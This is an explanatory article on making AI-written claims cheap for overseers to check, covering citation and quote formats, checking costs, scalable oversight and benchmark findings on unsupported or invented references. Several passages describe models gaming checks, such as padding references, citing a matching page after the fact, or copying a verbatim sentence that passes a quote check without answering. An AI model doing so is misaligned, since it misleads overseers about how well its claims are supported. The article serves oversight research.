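# Designing AI outputs whose claims are cheap to check

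## What checking a claim involves and what it costs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now write research reports, answer medical and legal questions and produce software. An overseer, who may be a person or a program, must decide whether to accept what they write. A claim is one statement in the output that can be right or wrong and that the overseer can check separately from the rest. Overseers can rarely repeat the model's work, so developers ask models to attach a pointer to each claim, which can be a link, a quoted passage, a line of code or a record of a command the model ran. A good pointer shows the overseer where to look, so a check that might otherwise take hours takes minutes or seconds.

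*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on this and found no shared vocabulary. Of these papers, 75% referred to citing evidence, 62% to attributing text to it and 13% to quoting it, with many using more than one of these terms.

### Who oversees, and why they cannot redo the work

While a company trains a model, hired raters compare its answers. After release, users decide whether to believe them. Editors and engineers review model-written text and code before anyone relies on it, and increasingly another model does the reviewing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. It quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another researcher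 described having little choice but to let a second copy of a model read what the first had produced. The paper argues that the volume of output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to follow.

Research reports raise the same problem. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepFact* that a single report can hold hundreds of checkable statements and that one hard statement can take hours to check. To build a test set for fact-checking programs, they recruited PhD-level specialists and generated reports on questions the specialists had posed in their own fields. Among the claims to be checked, they hid some whose correct verdict they already knew, and the specialists judged 60.8% of these correctly. About four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, a far higher share than in an ordinary report, so the figure mostly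 measures how well people catch planted errors. It is still a poor score for experts working in their own specialties who knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. The finished set of 944 claims took more than 400 expert-hours, including repeat rounds, or over 25 minutes a claim.

The same specialists did much better when an AI checker had assembled the evidence. They went back over the claims in three further rounds, each time with the checker's verdict and reasons in front of them, and their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. Some of that gain may come from seeing the same claims again. Pointers are meant to help in the same way, because judging evidence should be easier than assembling it.

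Checking a claim is harder when the model is better at the task than its overseer. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. Nobody can study that directly while experts still outperform the model, so the paper uses a design called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task on which the model beats ordinary people but not experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers with help from the model but not from experts, and an expert or an answer key grades them at the end. In the 2022 experiment, participants chatted with an unreliable assistant about specialist exam questions, and about short stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. They scored about 10 percentage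 points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The experiment was small, with 100 questions and results from four people for each task, and the model is now very old. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists two common approaches, giving the weaker overseer more computing power and having strong systems debate each other, but warns that they might not scale to superhuman systems.

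An overseer who is less capable than the AI can still judge something smaller than its whole output, provided that smaller thing matters. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues, in a claim it labels as opinion, that people should stop trying to judge every code change and instead judge the decisions and contracts that each change must satisfy, which are "short, stable, human-approved and far fewer than the changes". Pointing to a source paragraph similarly narrows what a reader has to judge about a single sentence. A non-specialist can often tell whether the paragraph supports the sentence, even when judging whether the sentence is true would take a specialist.

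### How a model learns from a score

Overseers also shape what the next model will do, because developers use their verdicts to train it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two main recipes. In the older one, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a single score that predicts people's preferences. Training then makes the main model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Where a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers can skip the reward model. The main model attempts each question several times, training makes the successful attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes over the same questions. Both recipes train the main model to increase a number called the reward.

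The reward depends only on what the overseer or the automatic checker (a program that scores whether a claim holds up) could detect. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) formalizes this for a checker that only accepts or rejects. If p(x) is the probability that the checker accepts the model's response to question x, training maximizes the average of p(x) over all questions. That average has no term for whether the accepted responses are correct, so a wrong answer that passes gets the same reward as a right one.

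*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) considers an overseer with a fixed budget for each check. Someone asks a model what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay, and the study may be real or the model may have invented it. If finding out takes more than the budget allows, the overseer sees the same text in both cases and gives the same reward, so training gets no signal that would favor honesty. A pointer that brings the check within budget lets the overseer tell the two cases apart. The proof applies to checking under time pressure while a system is in use; raters who label training data offline can take longer.

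### Four questions about one claim

In an invented example, a model writes, "The Tarn Mill Bridge opened in 1931 and carried 9,000 vehicles a day in its first year," and links to a page of local history. An overseer can check whether the link works, whether the page supports the whole claim, whether the page is true, and whether the model used the page to write the sentence. Any one of these checks can fail even when the other three pass.

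Suppose the model read an accurate page that contains exactly this information, but garbled the address, so the overseer lands on an error message. This is the easiest failure to notice, and Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, say the same of references that a model has invented. The error leaves the claim unchecked, but an overseer can easily mistake it for evidence that the claim is false. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing AI-written research reports, instructs its judging model that a page it failed to fetch does not contradict the claim.

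Now suppose the link works, but the page reads "opened in 1931, with a capacity of 9,000 vehicles a day". The page is right and the model drew on it, but the model misread capacity as traffic. The claim lacks support, which requires that the cited material, read by itself, backs the whole claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) tests for support by whether an ordinary reader would agree to the sentence "According to this passage, ..." with the claim filled in. The test allows some inference. A passage that gives George Harrison's birth date and the release date of "Wonderwall Music" supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, though the reader has to do the subtraction. A passage that backs only part of a claim fails the test, and *CompareDR* likewise grades a source that backs one component as partial. *Evaluating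 Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) found that citations in early commercial systems fully supported only 51.5% of the statements generated, and that only 74.5% of the citations supported the statement they accompanied.

Or the page contains both facts just as the model reported them, but the page is wrong because the bridge opened in 1932. The claim is then supported but false. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality out of their test, to be measured separately. Huang and colleagues object to checking only for support, because a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. In one case they found, the cited abstract supported a claim that medication for attention deficit disorder does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, but later studies with longer follow-up reported a modest increase in cardiovascular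 disease. *CompareDR* grades each claim's citation and truth separately, and forbids the judging model to use evidence found elsewhere to make up for a weak citation.

In the last case, the link works and the page is accurate and supports every word, but the model never relied on it. The model wrote the sentence from what it had learned in training, then attached a page that matched. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. In their example, a model that can already answer from training that Berlin is Germany's capital may cite a document that states this, or just as easily one about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) estimate that the model had not really used roughly one in seven of its citations on questions drawn from Wikipedia.

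An overseer who only wants to know whether the bridge opened in 1931 can ignore source use, because the claim is true if the page supports it and the page is right. Source use matters for later claims, once the overseer has begun to assume that the model looks things up. It is also the hardest of the four to check, since the sentence and the link look the same whether or not the model used the page.

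### A simple cost model

For a reader with a pointer in hand, checking support comes down to finding the relevant passage, reading it and deciding. If an output has n claims, the total time is

T = (locate₁ + read₁ + judge₁) + ... + (locateₙ + readₙ + judgeₙ).

The calculation below compares the time it takes to check a report of 40 claims when the claims link to whole pages and when they come with exact quotes. The times are illustrative, and the quote column assumes that a program has already confirmed that each quote appears in its source.

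| Step | Link to a whole page | Exact quote |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the passage | 2 min 40 s | 0 s |
| Read it | 1 min | 10 s |
| Judge support | 20 s | 20 s |
| One claim | 4 min | 30 s |
| 40 claims | 2 h 40 min | 20 min |

Nearly all the saving comes from locating and reading, since judging takes as long as before. Forty claims is modest for a report. The scientific manuscripts checked with *RefVerifier* (2026), a citation-checking tool, contained between 28 and 174 cited claims, with a median of 60.5. At the same illustrative times, checking 174 claims would take 1 hour 27 minutes instead of 11 hours 36 minutes. Locating also takes most of the time when a program does the checking. *RefVerifier* needed a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, and fetching the references typically took more than 65% of that. Yet most published methods leave the locating to the reader. In the survey by Schreieder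 and colleagues, 43% of the papers pointed to whole documents, 40% to paragraphs and 12% to single sentences.

Every reader has to spend T again. In the example, quotes save one reader 140 minutes and ten readers more than 23 hours, so extracting the quotes would soon be worthwhile even if that step were expensive. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) makes the same point about scientific papers, where the author can either record once which evidence supports which claim or leave each reviewer and reader to reconstruct it. Ma also argues that AI has made plausible text easy to produce without making it comparably easy to check. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), for example, models wrote misleading articles and an AI agent fact-checked them. With two inexpensive models, an article cost about 0.1 US cents to generate and over 20 cents to check.

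The cost of a check depends heavily on which question it answers. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) estimates that automatically checking one citation costs about 1.1 cents, or 44 cents for 40 claims. Huang and colleagues' checker searches the wider literature to find out whether a claim is true. It costs $0.21 to $1.16 per claim, depending on how many claims it handles together, or $8.40 to $46.40 for 40. On their test set, the cheapest setting gave the right verdict 76.3% of the time and the most expensive 83.4%. The simple model also omits work that no pointer removes. Ma's list of what a careful reader of a paper does includes recovering unstated assumptions and asking whether the method suited the question.

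When T is too high, overseers check only part of the output. *Understanding before verifying* recommends starting with the citations behind central conclusions and numerical findings. Mason and Anand measured how much partial checking helps, using four small models and 200 questions, half of which had no true answer. Without checks, 75.8% of the answers were acceptable. Checking the 10% that looked most doubtful, judged by the model's uncertainty about each successive word, raised this to 81.7%, and checking 30% raised it to 90.2%. The gains would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because half the test questions were designed to provoke made-up answers.

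None of these savings is worth much if the overseer stops catching errors. Suppose that 5 of the 40 claims are wrong. An overseer who reads whole pages finds 4 of them in 160 minutes. One who reads only the quotes finds 2 in 20 minutes, because in the other cases the sentence after the quoted one contradicts it. The second overseer saves 140 minutes but misses two more errors. That is worthwhile if an accepted error takes less than 70 minutes to fix, but it almost certainly isn't in a medical report. These numbers are invented too, but any real comparison has to count both time and missed errors.

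Pointers make oversight easier if overseers catch at least as many errors with the same effort or less. There is some reason to doubt that they do, and to worry that rewarding a model for supplying them invites gaming, meaning that the model raises its reward without making its claims any better supported. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people grade model answers, found that the evaluators tended to treat a large number of references as a sign of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

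## Choosing the form of the pointer

An exact quote saves the reader from searching a whole linked page for the relevant passage. A simple string-matching program can also confirm that the quote appears in the document, but with a bare link it can confirm only that the page opens.

| Form | What a simple program can check alone | What the overseer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a page | The page opens | Find the passage, read it, judge support |
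| Passage or sentence span | The document and position exist | Read the text, and sometimes the text around it, and judge support |
| Verbatim quote | The words appear in the source | Check the context and judge support |
| Highlighted text on a web page | The phrase is still on the page | Confirm that the highlight is in the right place, check the context, judge support |
| Repository, version, file and line range in code | The version, file and lines exist | Read the code and work out what it does |

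How the answer displays the pointer is a separate choice. Schreieder and colleagues distinguish six styles. The most common, used in 62% of the studies they surveyed, is an in-line marker directly after the claim. Other systems list references separately, show the retrieved passage, name the source within the sentence, embed a quote, or color the related words in the answer and the source. An in-line marker shows which source belongs to which claim, but it may lead to anything from a single sentence to a 300-page PDF. Quotes and coloring also show which words matter. In *HoT* (2025), an experiment with highlighted reasoning, people judged answers nearly 25% faster with the highlights.

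A link to a web page can highlight a specific phrase on it. The writer adds the phrase to the end of the page's address, and the browser finds and highlights it, without the page's author having to do anything. Google Chrome introduced this in 2020, according to TidBITS's *Text Fragments Enable Deep Linking on Web Pages* (2025). The phrase has to be distinctive because the browser stops at the first match. In an example from web.dev's *Boldly link where no one has linked before*, linking to a single common word highlighted the wrong part of the page. Including some of the neighboring text in the link fixes this.

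Models often misquote. In *VetScore* (2026), a test of veterinary answers, between 42% and 93% of excerpts matched their source exactly, depending on the model. Developers can train models to quote verbatim, as in Quote-Tuning, or have software copy the text. The programmer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing the software approach, called "deterministic quoting". In Anthropic's version, software splits the user's documents into sentences, the model cites those sentences, and software extracts the cited text. Anthropic can therefore guarantee, in its *Citations* documentation, that every pointer leads to a real place in the documents. The overseer must still judge whether the text there supports the claim.

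### Sources that change or disappear

A pointer that works today may fail next year. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were gone by 2023, as were about a fifth of those from 2021. A page can also stay up while its content changes, which researchers call content drift. *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks* (Bowers, Stanton and Zittrain, CJR, 2021) examined links in New York Times articles published since 1996. A quarter of the links to specific pages were dead. Of 4,500 that still opened, 13% no longer showed what the article had referred to. For example, a 2008 article linked to a city council member's page, but the address now leads to the district's current member. A program that tests only whether links open would miss this kind of change.

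A stored copy solves both problems, since the overseer sees the text that the model saw. It also helps a program tell a dead link from an invented one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) looks up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages. A copy there shows that the page once existed, and without one the method counts the address as invented. The paper calls its count a lower bound, but gaps in the archive should inflate it, because a real page that vanished before it was archived also counts as invented. In the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), about one in ten of 5.4 million sampled pages had disappeared without a copy, and another 18% were still online but not archived. It is safer for the system that writes the answer to save each page as it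 reads it. The live link is still worth keeping, because a saved copy will not show a later correction or retraction.

### References to code

Line numbers go out of date even faster. If someone adds ten lines at the top of a file, a reference to line 120 points to what used to be line 110. An ordinary link on GitHub, the code-hosting site, shows the latest version of a file, so the contents can change. GitHub's *Getting permanent links to files* recommends including a commit ID, which identifies one saved version of the whole repository, in the link. *Creating a permanent link to a code snippet* shows that the link can also select a range of lines.

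Even a permanent link fails if the host closes. Software Heritage's *SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID)* describes an identifier that does not depend on the host and has been an international standard since April 2025. According to the standard's abstract (ISO/IEC, 2025), software calculates the identifier from the file's contents, so anyone with a copy can recalculate it and confirm that nothing has changed, without consulting a central registry. The worked example under *Qualified identifiers* points to lines 9 to 15 of a file whose original host shut down in 2015. The identifier does not preserve the file, so someone still has to keep a copy.

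*Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* (Arafat, 2025) presents a system that rejects a code reference unless its lines overlap with code the system had retrieved. This catches a reference to a file that does not exist, or to lines 800–850 of a file that ends at line 664. The overlap check cannot detect that an answer left out a relevant file, because the lines the answer did cite can all be real. The paper nevertheless credits the check with catching an answer that cited the right routing code but left out the file that defines the relevant error. Finding that file requires following the import statements that connect one file to another, which the system also does.

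A line reference also cannot establish what the code does when it runs. To check a model's answer to questions such as whether a change fixes a bug, *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) uses formal verification, in which software checks a mathematical proof.

### Five ways to relate a sentence to its source

The time it takes to check a written answer also depends on how far the model's wording departs from the source. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) define five "operating points" between a search engine, which shows the sources, and a chatbot that writes freely. In their notation, u is a sentence in the answer and Q is the set of quotes it cites. Q ⇒ u means the quotes together establish everything in the sentence, and Q ⇔ u means the sentence also establishes everything in the quotes.

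Suppose the source reads, "The Tarn Mill Bridge opened in 1931, with a capacity of 9,000 vehicles a day."

| Operating point | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | u is itself the single quote in Q | The Tarn Mill Bridge opened in 1931, with a capacity of 9,000 vehicles a day. |
| Quoted | Q ⇔ u, and u contains each quote word for word | The Tarn Mill Bridge "opened in 1931, with a capacity of 9,000 vehicles a day". |
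| Paraphrased | Q ⇔ u | The Tarn Mill Bridge, which could carry 9,000 vehicles a day, entered service in 1931. |
| Entailed | Q ⇒ u | The Tarn Mill Bridge opened in the early 1930s. |
| Abstractive | Q ⇒ the cited part of u | The Tarn Mill Bridge opened in 1931 (cited) and brought new shops to the town (uncited). |

A cited passage Q supports a claim u if Q entails u, even if u omits something important. If a source reports that a drug relieved pain but raised blood pressure, it fully supports the claim "the drug relieved pain", which could still mislead a patient. Requiring u to entail Q as well protects against such omissions.

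Worledge and colleagues compared seven systems on 480 questions. The extractive system listed source snippets. For the quoted system, GPT-4 built answers from quotes in those snippets, then rewrote those answers for the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive systems. The other two systems were Google Gemini and a combination of GPT-4 and Google's Vertex tool that wrote an answer first and then looked for sources. The questions were ordinary Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that combine facts from several sources, and requests for medical advice. Thirty-one paid annotators rated how useful each answer seemed and judged, against a timer, whether the citations supported everything in each sentence.

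As answers moved from extractive to abstractive, perceived usefulness rose by up to 200%, the proportion of properly cited sentences fell by up to 50%, and sentences took up to three times as long to check. The usefulness figure is hard to interpret because annotators used a scale from 1 to 3, on which 200% is the largest possible rise. The timing result is more informative, because just paraphrasing quotes added over 40% to the time, and the slowdown also appeared among sentences with sound citations. GPT-4, which wrote the paraphrases, is now an old model, but readers would have to compare a paraphrase with its source whichever model wrote it.

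The largest differences involve GPT-4 with Vertex, so they reflect late citation as well as freer writing. That system properly cited 43.4% of its sentences, compared with about 76% for the abstractive system that started from chosen quotes. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) is more favorable to late citation. It found that adding citations after writing covered about twice as many relevant sources as citing during writing, and that human evaluators found slightly fewer hallucinated citations (37% against 41%).

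The failures also differed in how easily a reader could notice them. About 10% of sentences in quoted answers lacked full support, and two-thirds of those had no citation, which is obvious at a glance. In entailed answers the figure was about 15%, and two-thirds of those had a relevant citation that supported only part of the sentence, which a reader finds out only by checking. Only three of the 1,383 citations in quoted answers were to irrelevant text, and all three were quotes taken out of context. In one, the system answered a question about Indian property rights with a sentence that the source had listed as an option in a multiple-choice question.

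### How much of the source to cite

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, found that models cite poorly when they cite very short pieces of text. They divided documents into segments of 1 to 32 sentences and had four open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, cite the segments supporting each statement. Among statements that cited similar total amounts of text, citation quality was lowest with segments of one or two sentences and usually highest with segments of four to eight. Moving from the smallest segments to the best size raised the quality score by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%, and hardly changed how often the answers were correct.

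A sentence often depends on the sentences around it. In one example, a model cited the sentence that named Alberic III but not the nearby sentences that gave the relationship it had described. Models also cited many separate sentences for some statements. Statements with 8 to 15 cited sentences averaged about nine, of which only 30–39% were relevant.

Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, which counts a long segment as correct if any of it is relevant. Wang and colleagues answer that a second measure, whether all the cited text together supports the statement, does not have this bias. It also peaked below the largest segment size in 15 of 16 comparisons. This shows that longer is not always better, but not how much of the gain over single sentences is real. They also did not time human readers. After checking 200 statements, their impression was that they often had to read beyond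 very short citations and search within very long ones. Highlighting the key sentence inside its paragraph should help with both problems, and the annotators in the 2024 study saw quotes roughly this way.

### Sentences that draw on several sources

A pointer can also cover a larger or smaller part of the answer. Suppose the sentence "The Tarn Mill Bridge opened in 1931 and closed to trucks in 1978" cites two sources at the end. The reader may have to look for both dates in both sources, which takes up to four comparisons. If each pointer directly follows the date it supports, two are enough. With four claims and four sources, this placement reduces the number of comparisons from as many as 16 to 4. The same approach works for data extraction, where Anthropic gives an example with a separate citation for each extracted value.

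Splitting the sentence is not enough when it draws a conclusion from more than one source. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, the claim that Z is X's maternal grandfather needs one source that names X's mother and another that names the mother's father. Neither source supports the claim alone, so a program that tests sources one at a time will reject both. Testing every combination of ten sources would take 1,023 tests. Checking is easier if the model states the two premises, cites each one, and then draws the conclusion. The overseer then has two facts and one inference to check.

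Worledge and colleagues also want systems to drop any source whose removal leaves the claim fully supported. This gives readers less to read, but it is a poor rule for disputed facts, where a second independent source may be the best evidence that the first is right.

### Matching the form to the task

Worledge and colleagues recommend extractive or quoted answers when errors would have serious consequences and the source is already readable, such as when lawyers search legal documents or doctors read patient histories. They recommend abstractive answers for brainstorming or creative writing, because checking them matters little.

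The choice is hardest when the model must change the wording and errors could do serious harm, such as when it explains a medical record to a patient. For these cases they suggest paraphrased or entailed answers, with an expert still checking the result. Quotes alone often fail to answer questions that need reasoning. On multi-source questions, just over half of the quoted answers that scored below the top rating gave the premises without the conclusion. One answer can also mix forms. For example, a patient leaflet could quote the dose exactly and explain in plain language why it matters.

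For code, the best form of pointer depends on what the reviewer wants to know. A reviewer who wants to know where a program handles redirects needs a commit, a file and a line range. For a reviewer who wants to know whether a change fixed a bug, a record of a test failing before the change and passing after it is more useful.

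## Checking pointers in stages and counting the failures

A program can test thousands of links in the time an expert needs to judge one claim, so it pays to run the cheap checks first and keep people for what remains. The usual order is:

1. A program splits the output into claims and pairs each claim with its pointers.
2. It tests whether each cited source exists.
3. If the pointer includes a quote, it searches the source for those words.
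4. An automatic checker, usually another language model, reads the claim with the cited text and judges support.
5. People judge a sample, including some claims that the checker accepted.

Only the last two steps test support.

### Pairing claims with pointers

The pairing rule in the first step can change the result a lot. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 models back up clinical answers with quotes. It credited each citation only to the nearest claim before it, which meant that 49.6% of the claims by gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, had a citation. Letting a citation cover the three preceding claims raises the figure to 83.5%, because this model tends to put its citations at the end of the answer. The rule hardly matters for Anthropic's claude-opus-5 (98.0% against 98.3%), which usually cites each claim as it goes.

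*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) lets a citation cover every uncited sentence before it in the passage. This generous rule counts more sentences as cited, but some may have nothing to do with the source and then fail the support check. Conversely, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of claims had their evidence in a different source, cited elsewhere in the same response, so a reader who follows the nearest link won't find it.

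### References that do not exist

A model without web search has to produce references from what it learned in training, and it often invents them. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to supply the missing reference in each of 69 biomedical passages. Depending on the model, 10.2% to 98.4% of responses cited a paper that was not in any of four bibliographic databases. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time and invented 21.3% of the references it did give. The test is harsh because 50 of the passages came from papers whose own reference at that point was fabricated, so there may have been no obvious paper to cite.

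A reference with a real title can still have other errors. GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of responses, but only 48.1% also had the correct journal, year and authors. Across the models, the usual mistake was a correct first author followed by invented coauthors. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. A program that looks up the title and the identifier separately would pass that reference, so it should confirm that both lead to the same paper. More computation at the time of answering also helps. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) compared low and high reasoning effort on reference lists for 1,000 papers, and high effort gave more verifiable references.

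Systems with web search invent fewer references, but they still invent some. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that, across ten such systems, 5% to 18% of links did not open and 3% to 13% had no record in the Internet Archive. The share with no archive record was 10.7% for the two "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, and 4.8% for the simpler systems. Most of that gap comes from Google's agent, at 13.3%, while OpenAI's was at 3.5%.

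Three models given a tool to test and replace their own links cut the share that did not open from between 5% and 16% to under 1%. A much smaller model, gpt-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that it had already flagged. Paywalls and blocks on automated visitors left 10% to 20% of links unclassified. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked, so a program should not count every failed request as a dead link.

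Invented references now reach published papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 invented ones would appear in 2025. By August of that year, the rate ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science papers. In a set of bioRxiv preprints that journals later published, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites an earlier audit by Topaz's group, which found an invented reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

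At rates this low, most references that a program can't find are real. Zhao and colleagues' first database search left 4.9% of references unmatched. Removing non-academic sources cut this to 2.33%, and reading the titles more carefully cut it to 1.54%. They then searched Google Scholar, subtracted the unmatched rate from before chatbots existed, and counted only the excess as invented. This method can estimate the total but can't show which references are fake, so a person has to check each one. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), Arnold, Camp and colleagues checked 464 suspicious references in computing education papers by hand and confirmed 30 as invented.

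### Real quotes that prove too little

In their clinical test, Zhang and colleagues tracked claims through every stage of checking, a method they call a "claim funnel". They wrote 222 questions from four heart and diabetes guidelines, gave every model the same guideline sections, and instructed it to put a short verbatim quote after each claim. A program then compared the quotes with the guidelines, ignoring differences in capitals, dashes and spacing, and allowing an ellipsis if the pieces on either side appeared in the right order. Finally, a checker based on the model deepseek-v4-flash used the question, the claim and its quotes to classify the claim as fully, partly or not supported by the quotes.

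| Model | Claims | Had a matching quote | Quote fully supported the claim | Supported after a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 536 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 612 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| claude-opus-5 | 658 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 345 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 570 | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Each percentage in a row is a share of all that model's claims. If the table counted only claims with a matching quote, claude-haiku-4.5 would score 44.1%, above claude-opus-5 at 37.8%, but only because its claims without a matching quote would be excluded.

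All 1,065 quotes from claude-opus-5 were genuine, and 645 of its claims had a matching quote. The checker found 244 of these claims fully supported, 399 partly supported and 2 unsupported. Most of the failures added something the quote did not mention. For example, one answer advised low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to prevent preeclampsia, but the quote gave only the dose and the purpose, not the timing. In another 40 cases the claim was stronger than the source, such as when "may consider" becomes "should".

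Longer claims are harder to cover with a short quote, and over half of claude-opus-5's quoted claims had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of gpt-5.4's. Length explains only part of the gap between the models, because gpt-5.4 also did better on claims under 25 words (81.0% against 59.3%).

Much of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections that each model had been given. When Zhang and colleagues had the checker search those sections, it found quotes to complete another 316 of claude-opus-5's claims, which gives the 85.1%. So most of the shortfall came from the model's choice of quotes. I would put less weight on the 85.1% than on the 37.1%, because a program confirmed only that the new quotes were genuine, and the human reviewers tested the checker's verdicts on support but not its searches.

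The scores also depended on the wording of the instructions, which had asked for a "SHORT" passage. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, quotes became about a quarter longer, and full support rose to 54.0% for claude-opus-5 and 88.2% for gpt-5.4. Over three runs of the original test, claude-opus-5 scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%, so the headline figure is its lowest. A model can also pass this kind of check by copying a sentence from its source word for word, even if that sentence doesn't answer the question.

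### Citations to live web pages

Onweller and colleagues ran a similar test on research reports that cite the open web. They gave 14 models 130 research questions and scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were relevant. Factual support ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page would usually be reassured, even when the page does not contain the fact.

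They then varied how many times two of the models could call a tool, such as a web search, before writing.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, factual support | Claude Opus 4.6, factual support |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. That is plausible, but the size of the fall is uncertain because they do not say how many citations each figure is based on, and a report based on two searches may contain very few. The figures also fit poorly with the main test, where the leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls, yet GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than at any setting above two calls in the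 table.

The judging may make the citations look worse than they are. The model that judged relevance was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. The paper does not say how much text the model that judged factual support was given. If the same limit applied, that model would have missed any fact further down the page, and it had to fail a citation whenever it did not find the fact or was uncertain. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand but do not report how often they agreed with it.

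### Why other benchmarks report higher figures

Some of the questions came from DeepResearch Bench, which itself reports citation accuracy of 78% to 94%. Much of the difference between benchmarks comes from what they count as a success. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), for instance, counts a citation as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the statement. By a similar standard, 97.7% of claude-opus-5's claims in the clinical test would pass instead of 37.1%.

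The choice of denominator also matters, because "citation accuracy" could refer to either precision or recall. Citation precision is the share of citations that pass, while citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that their sources fully support. A statement that needs a citation but has none lowers recall without affecting precision. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured both on the same reports from AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia, and found 87.6% precision and 64.5% recall.

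Onweller and colleagues also score each source separately, which penalizes sentences that need two sources together. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, reports that no benchmark follows a claim from the citation to the passage to the reliability of the source. A score from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to a system tested on another.

### Finding the agent that made the error

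A research system often consists of several agents. In AI-Q, searchers collect web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. A fact or its citation can go wrong at any handover, and a failed check on the final report does not show at which one.

Hirsch and colleagues trace each faulty sentence backward, starting with the agent that wrote it. They compare the sentence with what that agent had received and look for four errors:

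- The input does not support the sentence, so the agent made something up.
- The input supports it, but only with material that had no citation.
- The input had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
- The agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all.

If they find none of these, they move to the agent that supplied the input and repeat the test. On 50 sentences, this method gave the same label as human reviewers 76% of the time.

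In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports traced to the orchestrator, and about 70% of the orchestrator's errors involved citations rather than invented content. The researcher agents made mistakes in 70.8% of their sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator, but many of their mistakes never reached the report. The method also stops at the first faulty agent it meets, so when a researcher and the orchestrator both made errors, it attributed the error to the orchestrator. In TrajectoryKit, a system built on a much smaller model, about 95% of the errors were inventions, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it.

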